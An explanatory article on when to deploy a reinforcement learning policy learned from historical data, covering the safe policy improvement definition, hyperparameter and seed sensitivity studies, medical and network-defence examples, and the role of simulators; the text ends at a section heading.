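# Deciding whether to deploy a reinforcement learning policy when tuning is fragile and a bad policy is costly

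## The deployment decision and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that produces rules for making decisions in sequence, where each decision changes the situation for the next and the result may become clear only at the end. Researchers have applied it to controlling robots, choosing advertisements and treating patients. In many of these settings, people already follow a rule that works tolerably well. Whoever is in charge must decide whether to replace it with the learned rule, usually before anyone has tried the new rule in practice.

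For example, doctors at a hospital in Michigan decide each day whether to give a patient who needs extra oxygen a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the body excrete salt and water and so relieves fluid in the lungs. Doctors differ a good deal on when to start and stop it. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) took the records of 36,570 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019 and trained a policy for giving the drug on those up to 2018. Using the 2019 stays, they estimated that the policy would have lowered deaths in hospital from 6.2% to 5.7%. No doctor had treated a patient by this policy, so the hospital had only the records of past treatment to help it choose between adopting the policy and keeping its present practice.

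### Basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The Michigan problem has two actions, giving the drug that day or withholding it. It has 60 situations, which the researchers formed by grouping patient-days with similar vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment. A policy here is therefore a list of 60 probabilities of giving the drug. Doctors also have an unwritten policy, which Lee and colleagues estimated from how often doctors gave the drug in each situation. The learned policy is mostly close to the doctors' policy. In 36 situations, where the choice seemed to matter little, it leaves the decision to the doctors, and in 22 more it recommends what most of them did. In the remaining two it always recommends the drug, which doctors gave on only about a third of such days in 2019.

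The records are the *historical data*. The doctors' policy is the *behaviour policy* because it produced those data. The learned policy is the *candidate policy* because the hospital has to decide whether to deploy it.

One patient's stay, set down as a run of situations, actions and rewards, is a *trajectory*. The reward is a number that scores what happened. In the Michigan data it is zero until the end of the stay (or the eighth day, if that comes earlier), and then +100 for a patient who lived and −100 for one who died. The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1:

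$$R(\tau)=\frac{\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\right)-R_-}{R_+-R_-}$$

Here τ is the trajectory, T is its length, r_t is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and R₋ and R₊ are the lowest and highest values the discounted sum can take. The *performance* of a policy π, ρ(π), is its expected return, roughly the average return over a very large number of patients treated under π. If we ignore the slight discount in the Michigan problem (γ = 0.99), a death has a return of 0 and a survival has a return of 1, so performance is the survival rate. The doctors' policy then has a performance of about 0.938 in 2019, and the candidate policy has an estimated performance of about 0.943.

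Lee and colleagues first used the records to estimate how likely a patient is to move from each situation to each of the others, with and without the drug. A procedure called value iteration then computes the total reward a patient can expect after each action in each situation. It starts from rough values and repeatedly replaces each one with the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation, until the values barely change. The learned policy takes the action with the higher value.

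In textbook reinforcement learning, the program tries an action, observes the result, adjusts its policy and tries again. If it overrates an action, it will soon choose that action, and the poor results will correct the mistake. In a hospital, every trial would involve a patient, so researchers usually train on a fixed set of records instead, which removes this correction. If doctors rarely took an action in some situation, a few lucky cases may make it look excellent, and the program cannot test it. Lee and colleagues therefore barred their policy from actions that doctors were unlikely to choose, and steered it away from situations and actions with little data in the records.

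How strictly to bar rare actions is a *hyperparameter*, a setting of the learning algorithm that someone fixes before training. The number of situations is another; the Michigan team tried values from 20 to 160 before settling on 60. Different settings produce different policies from the same records, and some may be much worse than others.

### Two ways to be wrong

The hospital can deploy a candidate policy that is worse than its present practice, or it can reject one that is better.

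Deploying a worse policy harms patients who would have done better if nothing had changed, and the hospital can discover the mistake only from their outcomes. This may take a long time. Distinguishing a death rate of 7.2% from one of 6.2% requires about 9,800 patients under each policy by a standard sample-size calculation (5% significance, 80% power), while the Michigan data for 2019 contain 6,805 stays.

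Rejecting a better policy also does harm. If the estimated reduction in deaths is right, keeping present practice means about 35 more deaths in a year like 2019. But the hospital can reconsider a rejection as new records accumulate, whereas it cannot undo the harm from a bad deployment. It also has years of outcomes from present practice, so it knows what to expect. For these reasons, deploying a worse policy is the more harmful error in many applications, but where present practice is very poor, delay may be the greater danger.

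In the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) considers a new treatment policy safe to deploy only if there is high confidence that it is at least as good as the current one. Engineers have also applied this rule outside medicine. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), for example, a vehicle keeps its current driving policy unless a cautious estimate of the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's.

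### Three questions that are easily confused

Someone who trains a policy on historical data will want to know which training settings are best, how well the resulting policy would perform, and whether the evidence is good enough to deploy it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Choosing training settings requires only ranking the policies correctly, and the best one may still be worse than current practice. Estimating performance produces a number for one policy, such as the 5.7% death rate in Michigan. The decision to deploy depends on how far that number could be from the truth and how much risk the hospital will accept.

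With the Michigan figures, that last point could change the decision. The estimated reduction in deaths was 0.52 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 1.05, so the data do not quite rule out that the candidate policy is slightly worse than the doctors. Lee and colleagues also report a one-sided p-value of 0.03, which a hospital that tolerates a 5% chance of error could accept as sufficient evidence, but one that tolerates only 1% could not.

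*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, a study of patients waking from general anaesthesia, contains all three kinds of work. The researchers trained 300 models to decide when to give a patient a breath, picked the best, and estimated its reward. They then compared a pessimistic estimate for that policy with an optimistic one for the clinicians, which is more relevant to deployment than the policy's rank among the 300 models. On the test data, the policy's 95% lower bound was 0.506 and the clinicians' 95% upper bound was 0.154, on a scale from −1 to 1.

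A good performance estimate may not be enough evidence to deploy a policy. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* describes a learned policy for choosing drugs to raise blood pressure in patients with septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The policy's estimated death rate was 27.9% on the patients used to train it and 37.9% on patients held out of training. The held-out estimate is more trustworthy and still compares well with the clinicians' 47.3%, but the researchers did not estimate a confidence interval for it. A hospital would therefore not know how wrong the estimate might be.

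Even an entirely favourable confidence interval may not settle whether to deploy a policy. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for starting vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure, and checked it on patients from 227 other American hospitals. The rule would start the drug in 87% of patients, against 31% under the clinicians, so adopting it would change the care of most people with the condition. Its estimated advantage in reward was 31, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. That interval reflects only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. It does not account for confounding, which Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves warn about, meaning that something absent from the records may have influenced both what the doctors did and how the patients fared. A critical-care physician quoted in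 CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* denied that the study shows reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. Lee and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own result, and regard an evaluation on past records as a preliminary step towards a prospective study.

### The 2015 definition of safety

Thomas and colleagues turned the deployment question into a precise requirement on the learning algorithm. The user chooses two numbers. The *baseline*, ρ₋, is the least performance that the user will accept, usually that of the policy in use. The *allowed error rate*, δ, is the largest probability that the user will accept of ending up with a policy below the baseline. The algorithm A receives the historical data D and returns either a policy or the answer "No Solution Found". It is safe if

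$$\Pr\big(A(D)\ \text{is a policy with}\ \rho(A(D))<\rho_-\big)\le\delta$$

The probability is over the different sets of records the hospital could have collected from the same kind of patients and the same doctors. With a baseline of 0.938 and δ = 0.05, if the algorithm were run on many such sets, at most 5% of the runs may result in a policy being proposed under which fewer than 93.8% of patients survive.

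Two further conditions make the definition demanding. First, a safe algorithm may assume only that the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend, with fixed probabilities, on the current state and the action, though the decision-maker may not see the whole state. If bacteria become resistant to a drug after the hospital has collected its records, those probabilities change, so the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Second, the guarantee must hold for any hyperparameter settings.

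That second condition makes the definition useful where tuning is fragile. Bad settings may still produce a bad candidate policy, but a safe algorithm must then withhold it, except with probability at most δ. Poor tuning therefore leads to a missed improvement instead of putting patients at risk. Thomas and colleagues achieve this with a safety test on data kept separate from the training data, but their algorithms tend to need more data than ordinary ones before they change the policy.

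The definition limits the chance of deploying a worse policy but not the chance of rejecting a better one, so an algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found" is safe but useless. Thomas points out that a safe algorithm may also propose only bad policies. Suppose that no policy can reach the baseline, and that an algorithm answers "No Solution Found" 95 times in 100 and otherwise names a policy. It is safe at δ = 0.05, yet every policy it proposes is bad. A hospital that receives a policy from a safe algorithm therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the policy meets the baseline with 95% confidence, because the guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the times it proposes nothing.

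Thomas and colleagues distinguish a safe algorithm from a safe policy. They call a policy safe when the data support, with confidence 1 − δ, the claim that it performs at least as well as the baseline. "Safe" here describes what someone can justifiably believe about the policy from the records, which can never fully settle whether the policy is good or bad.

Later work has kept the core of the definition and varied the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) repeats it almost word for word. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course, states it as a guarantee of not switching to a policy worse than the current one, with probability at least 1 − δ. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses "safe policy improvement" to mean a guarantee of doing no worse than the policy that collected the data. *Safe Policy Improvement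 with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) is more lenient and allows the new policy to perform worse than the old one by a small margin ζ.

Researchers also use "safe" for a different problem, limiting harm during training. A robot that learns by trial and error may fall or break something, and work on safe exploration tries to limit such harm. Control engineers, for instance, design controllers that provably keep a system out of certain dangerous states, though they typically need to know a good deal in advance about how the system behaves. A program that learns from hospital records can harm patients only once it is deployed, and the 2015 definition applies to that risk.

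At that point, the definition limits only the shortfall in average return, so a policy could raise survival overall, lower it for the oldest patients, and still meet the baseline. The choice of reward also matters. In the Michigan problem, the reward counts only deaths, so a policy that saved a few lives but caused many kidney injuries would count as an improvement.

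## How much a policy depends on its hyperparameters

A learning algorithm cannot run until someone chooses its hyperparameters, and newer algorithms have more of them. Q-learning, a basic method from 1989, has three. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, has 16, and its successor Rainbow has 25, according to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* by Adkins, Bowling and White (2024). These counts omit the settings for the neural network's shape.

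*Hyperparameter sensitivity* is how much the trained policy's performance changes when the hyperparameters change but the algorithm and task stay the same. Almost any reasonable settings will work if sensitivity is low, but if it is high, someone has to search for good ones, usually by running the policies and seeing how they perform.

### Other reasons why results differ

Training the same algorithm twice with the same hyperparameters can still produce two different policies. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. Neural networks usually start from random numbers, and each run then trains on different data, because the task involves chance or the program happens to choose different actions. In a simulation, a number called the *random seed* fixes all these random draws, so researchers measure this variation by repeating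 the training with new seeds. Patterson and colleagues did so 30 times in a simple maze and found a large gap between the best and the worst run.

Results also depend on implementation details, the coding choices that an algorithm's description leaves open. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives an example from Atari. Some games give the player several lives, and the code can end a training episode when the player loses one life or only when the game is over. Two widely used libraries default to the first and two others to the second, and the choice can change DQN's scores a great deal. Someone comparing scores from different libraries could easily mistake the effect of this choice for a difference between algorithms.

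Castro recounts that in 2018 Henderson and colleagues showed how strongly results depend on the network's architecture, the scaling of rewards and the implementation. In another case he describes, one team reported that its new method, SimPLe, beat Rainbow at learning Atari games from about two hours of play. Another team then tuned Rainbow properly for that amount of play and found it significantly stronger.

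Finally, good settings for one task may be poor for another. Adkins and colleagues report one set of hyperparameters that was among the best for teaching a simulated cheetah to run but did badly at teaching a simulated swimmer to swim. An operator who copies settings from a published success may therefore get poor results on a different task.

### Why small changes can have large effects

A reinforcement learning program produces part of the data it learns from, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. By contrast, when a program learns to recognise tumours from labelled scans, poor hyperparameters may produce a poor classifier, but they do not change the labels.

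Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. That value is an estimate, so any error in it passes into the estimate for the previous step.

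The *learning rate* sets how far one result moves an estimate. Suppose a program that learns by trial and error rates treatment A at 0.90 and treatment B at 0.85, both correctly, and always gives the treatment with the higher rating. Then a patient on treatment A dies, which counts as a return of 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, A's rating falls to 0.891 and the program continues to give it. With a learning rate of 0.5, A's rating falls to 0.45. The program then gives the worse treatment until B's rating drops below 0.45, and it gathers no data on A that could correct the mistake. Trial and error therefore corrects overrated actions much better than underrated ones. However, a very low learning rate corrects all errors slowly. At 0.01, it takes about 69 patients to halve an error in a treatment's rating. The best learning rate therefore depends on how noisy the returns are and how much data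 there is, which differ from task to task.

The *discount factor* γ determines how much errors accumulate. If every target overstates the true value by e, on top of the error it inherits from the next step, the total error b in a long task settles where b = e + γb, so b = e/(1 − γ). That is 10e with γ = 0.9 and 100e with γ = 0.99. But lowering γ also changes which policy counts as best. In the Michigan problem, which follows patients for up to eight days, γ = 0.99 makes a death on the eighth day count 93% as much as a death on the first. With γ = 0.9 it would count 48% as much, which would increase the reward for postponing deaths instead of preventing them. Castro points out that when the same algorithm runs with two discount factors, it is not clear which of the two optimal policies is better.

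When a program trains on historical data, the policy no longer affects which data the program learns from, but the feedback through targets remains. The formula takes the highest of several estimates, which tends to be one inflated by luck, and the program can't test the treatment to discover the error. Designers therefore add *regularisation*, a penalty on something they want to limit, such as departing from the behaviour policy. Suppose the usual treatment has an estimated value of 0.93 and a rare one, after a few lucky cases, has 0.97. The policy keeps the usual treatment if the penalty on the rare one is 0.05, but switches if it is 0.03. The inflated value then enters the targets for the day before and may change the choice of treatment there too. A very large penalty prevents this, but the policy then just copies the doctors.

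### A measure of sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues define an algorithm's sensitivity as the amount it gains when someone tunes it separately for each task. Returns on different tasks may differ by orders of magnitude, so they first put them on a common scale:

$$\Gamma(\omega,e,h)=\frac{\hat p(\omega,e,h)-p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e)-p_5(e)}$$

Here ω is the algorithm, e is the task, and h is a *configuration*, meaning one value for every hyperparameter. The quantity p̂ is the average return during training, taken over many runs, and p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the results on that task. The sensitivity is then

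$$\Phi(\omega)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\max_{h}\Gamma(\omega,e,h)\;-\;\max_{h}\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\Gamma(\omega,e,h)$$

where 𝓔 is the set of tasks. The first term is the average score when each task gets its own best configuration. The second is the average score of the best single configuration for all tasks. For example, take two tasks and three configurations:

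| Configuration | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

If we tuned each task separately, we would use A for task 1 and C for task 2 and average 0.95. The best single configuration is B, which averages 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

This number measures how much we lose by using the same settings for every task, but not how much harm a careless choice could do. If we added a fourth configuration that scored 0 on both tasks, the sensitivity would still be 0.20. With only one task, the two terms are equal, so the sensitivity is always zero, however bad some configurations are. A hospital with one treatment problem would learn more from the spread of scores across configurations on that problem.

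Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps while interacting with the task. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, including two learning rates, which gives 625 configurations. They trained each configuration 200 times on each of five simulated walking, running and swimming tasks. They did the same for six variants of PPO that rescale some of the quantities used in training, for a total of over 4.3 million runs.

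None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity, although some researchers had expected this kind of rescaling to make PPO easier to tune. Three of the variants rescale the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. All three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, and in two of them the sensitivity rose by more than the score. Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from a greater reliance on tuning.

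These results probably understate the danger of bad settings. Adkins and colleagues dropped any configuration that diverged (training broke down numerically) in more than 10% of its runs, and for the rest they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. The measure also depends on the choice of tasks, and adding several easy ones could make an algorithm look less sensitive than it is. Adkins and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find so much sensitivity across five fairly similar tasks.

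They also counted how many hyperparameters someone must tune for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some variants, the score levelled off once three of the four were tuned. For others, it kept rising almost linearly, so leaving any hyperparameter untuned lowered the score.

### JumpStart: training on fixed data

PPO learns by trying out actions, which a hospital would not allow. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied algorithms that learn from fixed datasets, as the Michigan team did. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, which took nearly a million hours on graphics processors. Half the datasets come from simulated robots and mazes and half from Atari games. Five of the algorithms ran on all the datasets, and the other five only on the robots and mazes. For each pairing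 of algorithm and dataset, they tried up to about 200 configurations and scored every trained policy by running it for 100 episodes in the simulator. A score of 0 is the return of random actions, and 1 is the average return in the dataset.

Tuning changed which algorithms looked best. On 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues compared their tuned policies with policies from the original programs, using the published or closest available settings. Of two algorithms that try to avoid actions the data do not cover, BCQ ranked above IQL with the published settings and below it after tuning. The two sets of policies came from different code, so implementation details may explain part of the change. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the actions in the data, had often come near the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it was closer to the middle on robot and maze tasks, and a version that discards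 the poorer trajectories came first on Atari.

They also compared the effect of hyperparameters with that of random seeds. Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% after they removed outlying configurations. The size of the difference depends partly on the range searched, and they searched a wide one, with most learning rates running from 0.00001 to 0.01. Among the best quarter of configurations, hyperparameters and seeds affected scores about equally. So there seems to be a fairly broad region of good settings, with the large losses coming from settings outside it.

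Usually one to three hyperparameters account for most of the effect on the score. Omi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score, then each hyperparameter's share of the total correlation. For BCQ, the top three of 11 hyperparameters together typically had 71% of the total, compared with 27% if all 11 were equally important. For ReBRAC, which penalises departures from the data, the top three of nine had 86%.

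The important hyperparameters often change from one dataset to another. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm across the games as a whole. On robots and mazes, the discount factor mattered most for BCQ, the strength of regularisation for ReBRAC, and the size of the network for Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a requested return. The order can change even for a single algorithm. ACT, a robotics method that predicts several actions at once, depends mainly on its learning rate overall, but on some datasets it depends more on how many of those actions it carries out before predicting again. Tuning only the learning rate, as many people do, could therefore miss the setting that matters most. Measuring importance by rank correlation may also miss some effects, because the correlation can be close to zero when the best value lies in the middle of the range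 and both extremes are bad.

Omi and colleagues then looked for better default settings. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of configurations from each task in a group and took the median of each hyperparameter (or the most common choice for non-numeric ones). They tested these defaults for six algorithms on 25 tasks not used to choose them. The average of the middle half of the scores rose from 0.47 with a software library's existing defaults to 0.70. Full tuning on each task reached 0.93, so the new defaults gave half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new task.

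The average shortfall below a score of 1 was 0.55 with the old defaults, 0.41 with the new ones and 0.27 after full tuning, so the new defaults gave half the improvement of full tuning. Omi and colleagues think the other half is hard to recover without a search, since both the important hyperparameters and their best values change from task to task. They recommend the new defaults as a starting point and suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical budget for tuning.

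This approach will probably help less in medicine. Researchers found good defaults for new robot tasks by running thousands of policies on many other simulated tasks and keeping the settings of the best ones. No hospital has a comparable collection of treatment problems, and nobody has shown that settings from robots and games suit patient records. Without a simulator, a hospital would also have to choose among its 25 to 50 trained policies using only historical data.

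The best choice of algorithm also depends on the data. CQL, which is designed to keep its value estimates low, came last of ten on robots and mazes but third of five on Atari. Rankings also transferred poorly between datasets recorded from people, hand-written controllers and learned policies. Omi and colleagues trained a program to recommend three algorithms from a description of the dataset. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its recommendations included the best algorithm 63% of the time, compared with 47% for always recommending the three with the best average.

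### Variation between identical runs

Even with good hyperparameters, an unlucky random seed can produce a bad policy. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect by training PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks with every hyperparameter fixed. On 48 of these tasks, they did the same with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the task and plan with it.

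Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a percentage of the possible range of scores. For example, if the middle 90% of runs score between 200 and 900 out of 1,000, the spread is 70%. PPO's spread was close to 70% on a task in which a simulated walker has to stand up. Over the 21 tasks that all four algorithms could learn reasonably well, the average spread was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. In their experiments with ordinary image classifiers, the spread was never more than 5%.

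These figures describe the average return over all of training, but an operator cares more about the policy at the end. Over the last 100,000 steps, the spread was larger for PPO (33%) and SAC (25%) and slightly smaller for TD-MPC2 (17%) and TD-MPC (11%).

An average can hide failed runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO's runs failed while the others learned. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that excluded the failed runs' scores. Standard deviations work best for bell-shaped distributions, and Tanaka and Mahmood could statistically reject that shape in about two-thirds of their experiments with PPO and SAC. A confidence interval for the mean is no better for judging the risk of failure, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows while the chance that the next run fails stays the same.

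Tanaka and Mahmood never varied the hyperparameters, so their results don't contradict JumpStart, where seeds mattered less than hyperparameters. Their algorithms also gather their own data, so a bad start can lead to bad data and then to worse decisions. The algorithms in JumpStart all trained on the same fixed data whatever the seed, which probably makes their results vary less. Someone who trains on historical data loses only computing time to an unlucky seed, provided they can tell the policy is bad before they deploy it.

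### Medicine and network defence

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues examined a method for learning how to stabilise the circulation of patients with sepsis. They varied the patient information given to the program, the network's architecture, the length of a time step, the reward and the random seed, and found that these choices could change the learned policy significantly. Only some of these are hyperparameters in the narrow sense, since the reward and the time step are part of the problem's definition and the seed controls randomness in training. But a hospital has to choose all of them, and two teams with the same records could reasonably choose differently and recommend different treatment.

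In some later medical studies, including the Michigan and ventilation studies, researchers searched over such choices before selecting a policy. But the largest studies of sensitivity have used simulators, where researchers can measure each policy's performance by running it.

A bad policy can also be costly in network defence. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained PPO to protect a simulated company network of 13 computers from an intruder. They compared a software library's default settings with three alternatives that each changed one hyperparameter: the learning rate, the discount factor, or the limit on how far a single update can move the policy. They trained each version 20 times for 2.5 million steps and found that changing one hyperparameter could drastically change the final results. Some of the difference may reflect how quickly each version learned, because the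 versions with a new learning rate or discount factor were still improving when training stopped.

In a second experiment, McFadden and colleagues changed how the problem was posed and left the hyperparameters alone. A program that searches websites for security flaws had been receiving the same description for several different situations. When they gave each situation its own description, the average share of flaws the program found over 20 runs rose from 75% to 85%. The 95% confidence intervals, 59% to 91% and 77% to 94%, overlap a good deal, so this is weaker evidence of improvement than the averages suggest.

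A review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, published between 2018 and 2025, found that only 21 reported their hyperparameters in full and 21 reported none. Thirty-eight of the papers did not analyze how results varied between training runs. A security team reading one of those 38 cannot tell whether the published policy is typical of the method or came from a lucky seed.

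## Why this dependence discourages deployment

Omi and colleagues could try nearly 163,000 policies because a bad policy in a simulator harms nobody. An operator without a simulator has to try policies on patients, machines or customers. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that learns to run a water treatment plant's pumps, mixing tanks and chemical treatments. Testing poor hyperparameters on a real plant could cause a serious failure. The paper calls extreme sensitivity to hyperparameters one of the major roadblocks to applying reinforcement learning.

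The argument for that view has five premises:

1. A policy's performance depends heavily on the hyperparameters.
2. Nobody knows good values for a new task in advance.
3. Finding them by trial means running poor policies on the real system.
4. In some settings, running one poor policy costs more than the operator can expect to gain from a good one.
5. The operator has no adequate substitute for trial.

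If all five premises are true, a prudent operator will keep the current policy. This conclusion applies only where a poor policy is that costly, so a success at recommending videos does not refute it. To support the first premise, Wang and colleagues also cite experiments that found significant sensitivity on physical robots.

### What it costs to tune by trial

Suppose an operator tries 20 settings on the real system for 100 trajectories each. Half of the resulting policies perform 0.2 below the present policy and the other half equal it. The ten poor policies lose 10 × 100 × 0.2 = 200 units of return. Suppose also that these trials lead the operator to a further setting, whose policy performs 0.2 better than the present one. It recovers the loss after 1,000 trajectories. In general, the number of trajectories needed is

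$$N=\frac{k\,n\,f\,d}{g}$$

where k is the number of settings, n is the number of trajectories for each, f is the fraction of settings that are poor, d is their shortfall and g is the gain from the policy finally chosen. A large online shop might serve 1,000 customers in a few minutes, so it should clearly run the trials. Even if the search had only one chance in ten of finding the better policy, the shop would break even on average after 10,000 customers.

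Deployment would be much harder to justify at the Michigan hospital. About 93.8% of its patients already survive, so no policy can gain more than 0.062 per patient, while a poor one can lose far more. If the gain is 0.005, as Lee and colleagues estimated, the hospital would need 40,000 patients to recover 200 units, or about six years of admissions at the 2019 rate. Testing each setting on 100 patients would not show which policy is best, because the standard error of a survival rate near 94% would be about 2.4 percentage points, almost five times the estimated gain.

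An operator can reduce the loss by abandoning settings that start badly. Stopping each poor policy after 20 trajectories would cut the loss from 200 units to 40, but it could also discard a good policy after an unlucky start. Stopping early does not help if the first bad trajectory does the damage.

The calculation also assumes that later gains can make up for earlier losses. In the Michigan problem, a unit of return is a life. The 200 patients who died in the trials would not benefit from the improvement. Before hospitals test a new treatment on patients, they normally need some reason to think that it may be as good as the old one. Someone who expects half of the settings to produce a much worse policy has no such reason for a setting picked at random.

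In a factory, an accident can also prevent the later gains. Suppose each trajectory under a poor policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the plant. The ten poor policies run 1,000 trajectories in total, so the chance of losing the plant is 63%, and the operator could then never use the better policy there. The return does not reflect the size of this loss, because it cannot fall below 0 for a single trajectory, whether the operator loses one batch or the whole plant.

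### Settings that work elsewhere

An operator might avoid trials by starting from settings that worked on other tasks. The defaults from JumpStart gave half the benefit of full tuning on unfamiliar tasks, but the operator still can't be sure whether a particular policy is any good. Wang and colleagues discuss two other ways to reduce tuning. Some methods adjust hyperparameters during training, but they have hyperparameters of their own. Others compute the values from a formula, which researchers usually have to derive separately for each algorithm.

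Knowledge of the task can do more. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, trained a policy to decide how much stock to order for Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace. Instead of letting a neural network choose any order, they had it choose a target for total stock:

$$\text{order}=\max\{\text{target}-\text{stock on hand or on the way},\,0\}$$

Under the target rule, a warehouse with a target of 500 units and 320 in stock or on the way orders 180. Inventory managers have long thought about ordering this way, and the policy starts with that structure instead of having to discover it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, reports that the rule reduced the number of tuning configurations PPO needed to beat a rival training method from 32 to seven. For another algorithm, DDPG, the number fell from 17 to 11.

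By October 2025, the policy was ordering stock for all of Tmall's products, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. In a pilot on a hand-picked tenth of international products, goods spent 9.5 fewer days in stock and products ran out less often. When Alibaba extended the policy to all products, time in stock fell by only one or two days, and products ran out as often as before. The smaller figures are a better guide to the policy's value, although they depend on a simulation of what the old policy would have done.

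DeepStock weakens the claim that good settings cannot be known in advance, since experts can rule out many bad ones. But even seven trials would be too many for a hospital if some meant running a dangerous policy. Alibaba could compare its candidates on 55,000 recorded trajectories of 90 days each. Those comparisons are probably reliable because the size of an order has little effect on what customers want, so the firm can replay past demand and compute the stock that another policy would have left. A hospital cannot replay a patient's illness in this way because the treatment changes its course.

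### Accurate simulators

With an accurate simulator, an operator can run any number of poor policies without harm. This is useful in nuclear fusion research, where a tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields and instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues published a controller that they had trained in simulation and then run on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that this controller computes its commands directly from raw magnetic measurements, whereas conventional controllers first reconstruct the plasma's shape. A team that trains in simulation can also tune there and run only the chosen policy on the machine.

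*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up from Google DeepMind and the Lausanne laboratory, reports that even with a simulator, reinforcement learning still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional control. It was less accurate, left a persistent error in the plasma's properties and took a long time to learn each new task. The researchers reduced these problems in simulation and confirmed the improvement on TCV. Others have since trained controllers for different machines, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a demonstration on DIII-D, an American tokamak. These results show that policies can transfer from a simulator to a real machine. They don't show that operators would accept the risk in a commercial power plant, because these are research machines, where a failed run usually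 wastes an experiment.

Sometimes the simulator is exact. Rawat describes MuZero-RC, a program that chooses how strongly to compress each frame of a video. The video encoder is software, so the program could train on 20,000 videos without any viewer seeing a bad result. It now runs on part of YouTube's live traffic, where it has cut the number of bits by 4% on average. Its designers also removed a fragile hyperparameter, a penalty for exceeding the allowed number of bits, because no single penalty suited every video. They replaced it with a rule that rewards the program for beating its own past results, first on staying within the limit and then on picture quality.

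Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) find in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that successful applications of deep reinforcement learning tend to share two features: the program can interact extensively with the real environment or an accurate simulator, and the environment changes little afterwards. They give the example of a program that beat champion players of Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. It trained entirely in simulation and then raced as a fixed policy. The simulator was the game itself, so nothing could go wrong in the transfer from training to racing.

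Programs that deal with people rarely have these advantages. Gazi and colleagues discuss phone apps that learn when to send someone a health message. Each person responds differently, and people's habits and phones change within a few years, so data from one group may not apply well to the next. The program also cannot experiment freely, because a person who gets too many badly timed messages may delete the app. This harm is mild but hard to reverse, since the program can then no longer help that person or learn from them. An operator can also train a simulator on historical data, as Wang and colleagues propose for the water plant, but its predictions are least reliable for actions that appear rarely in the data.

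### Tuning on the real system

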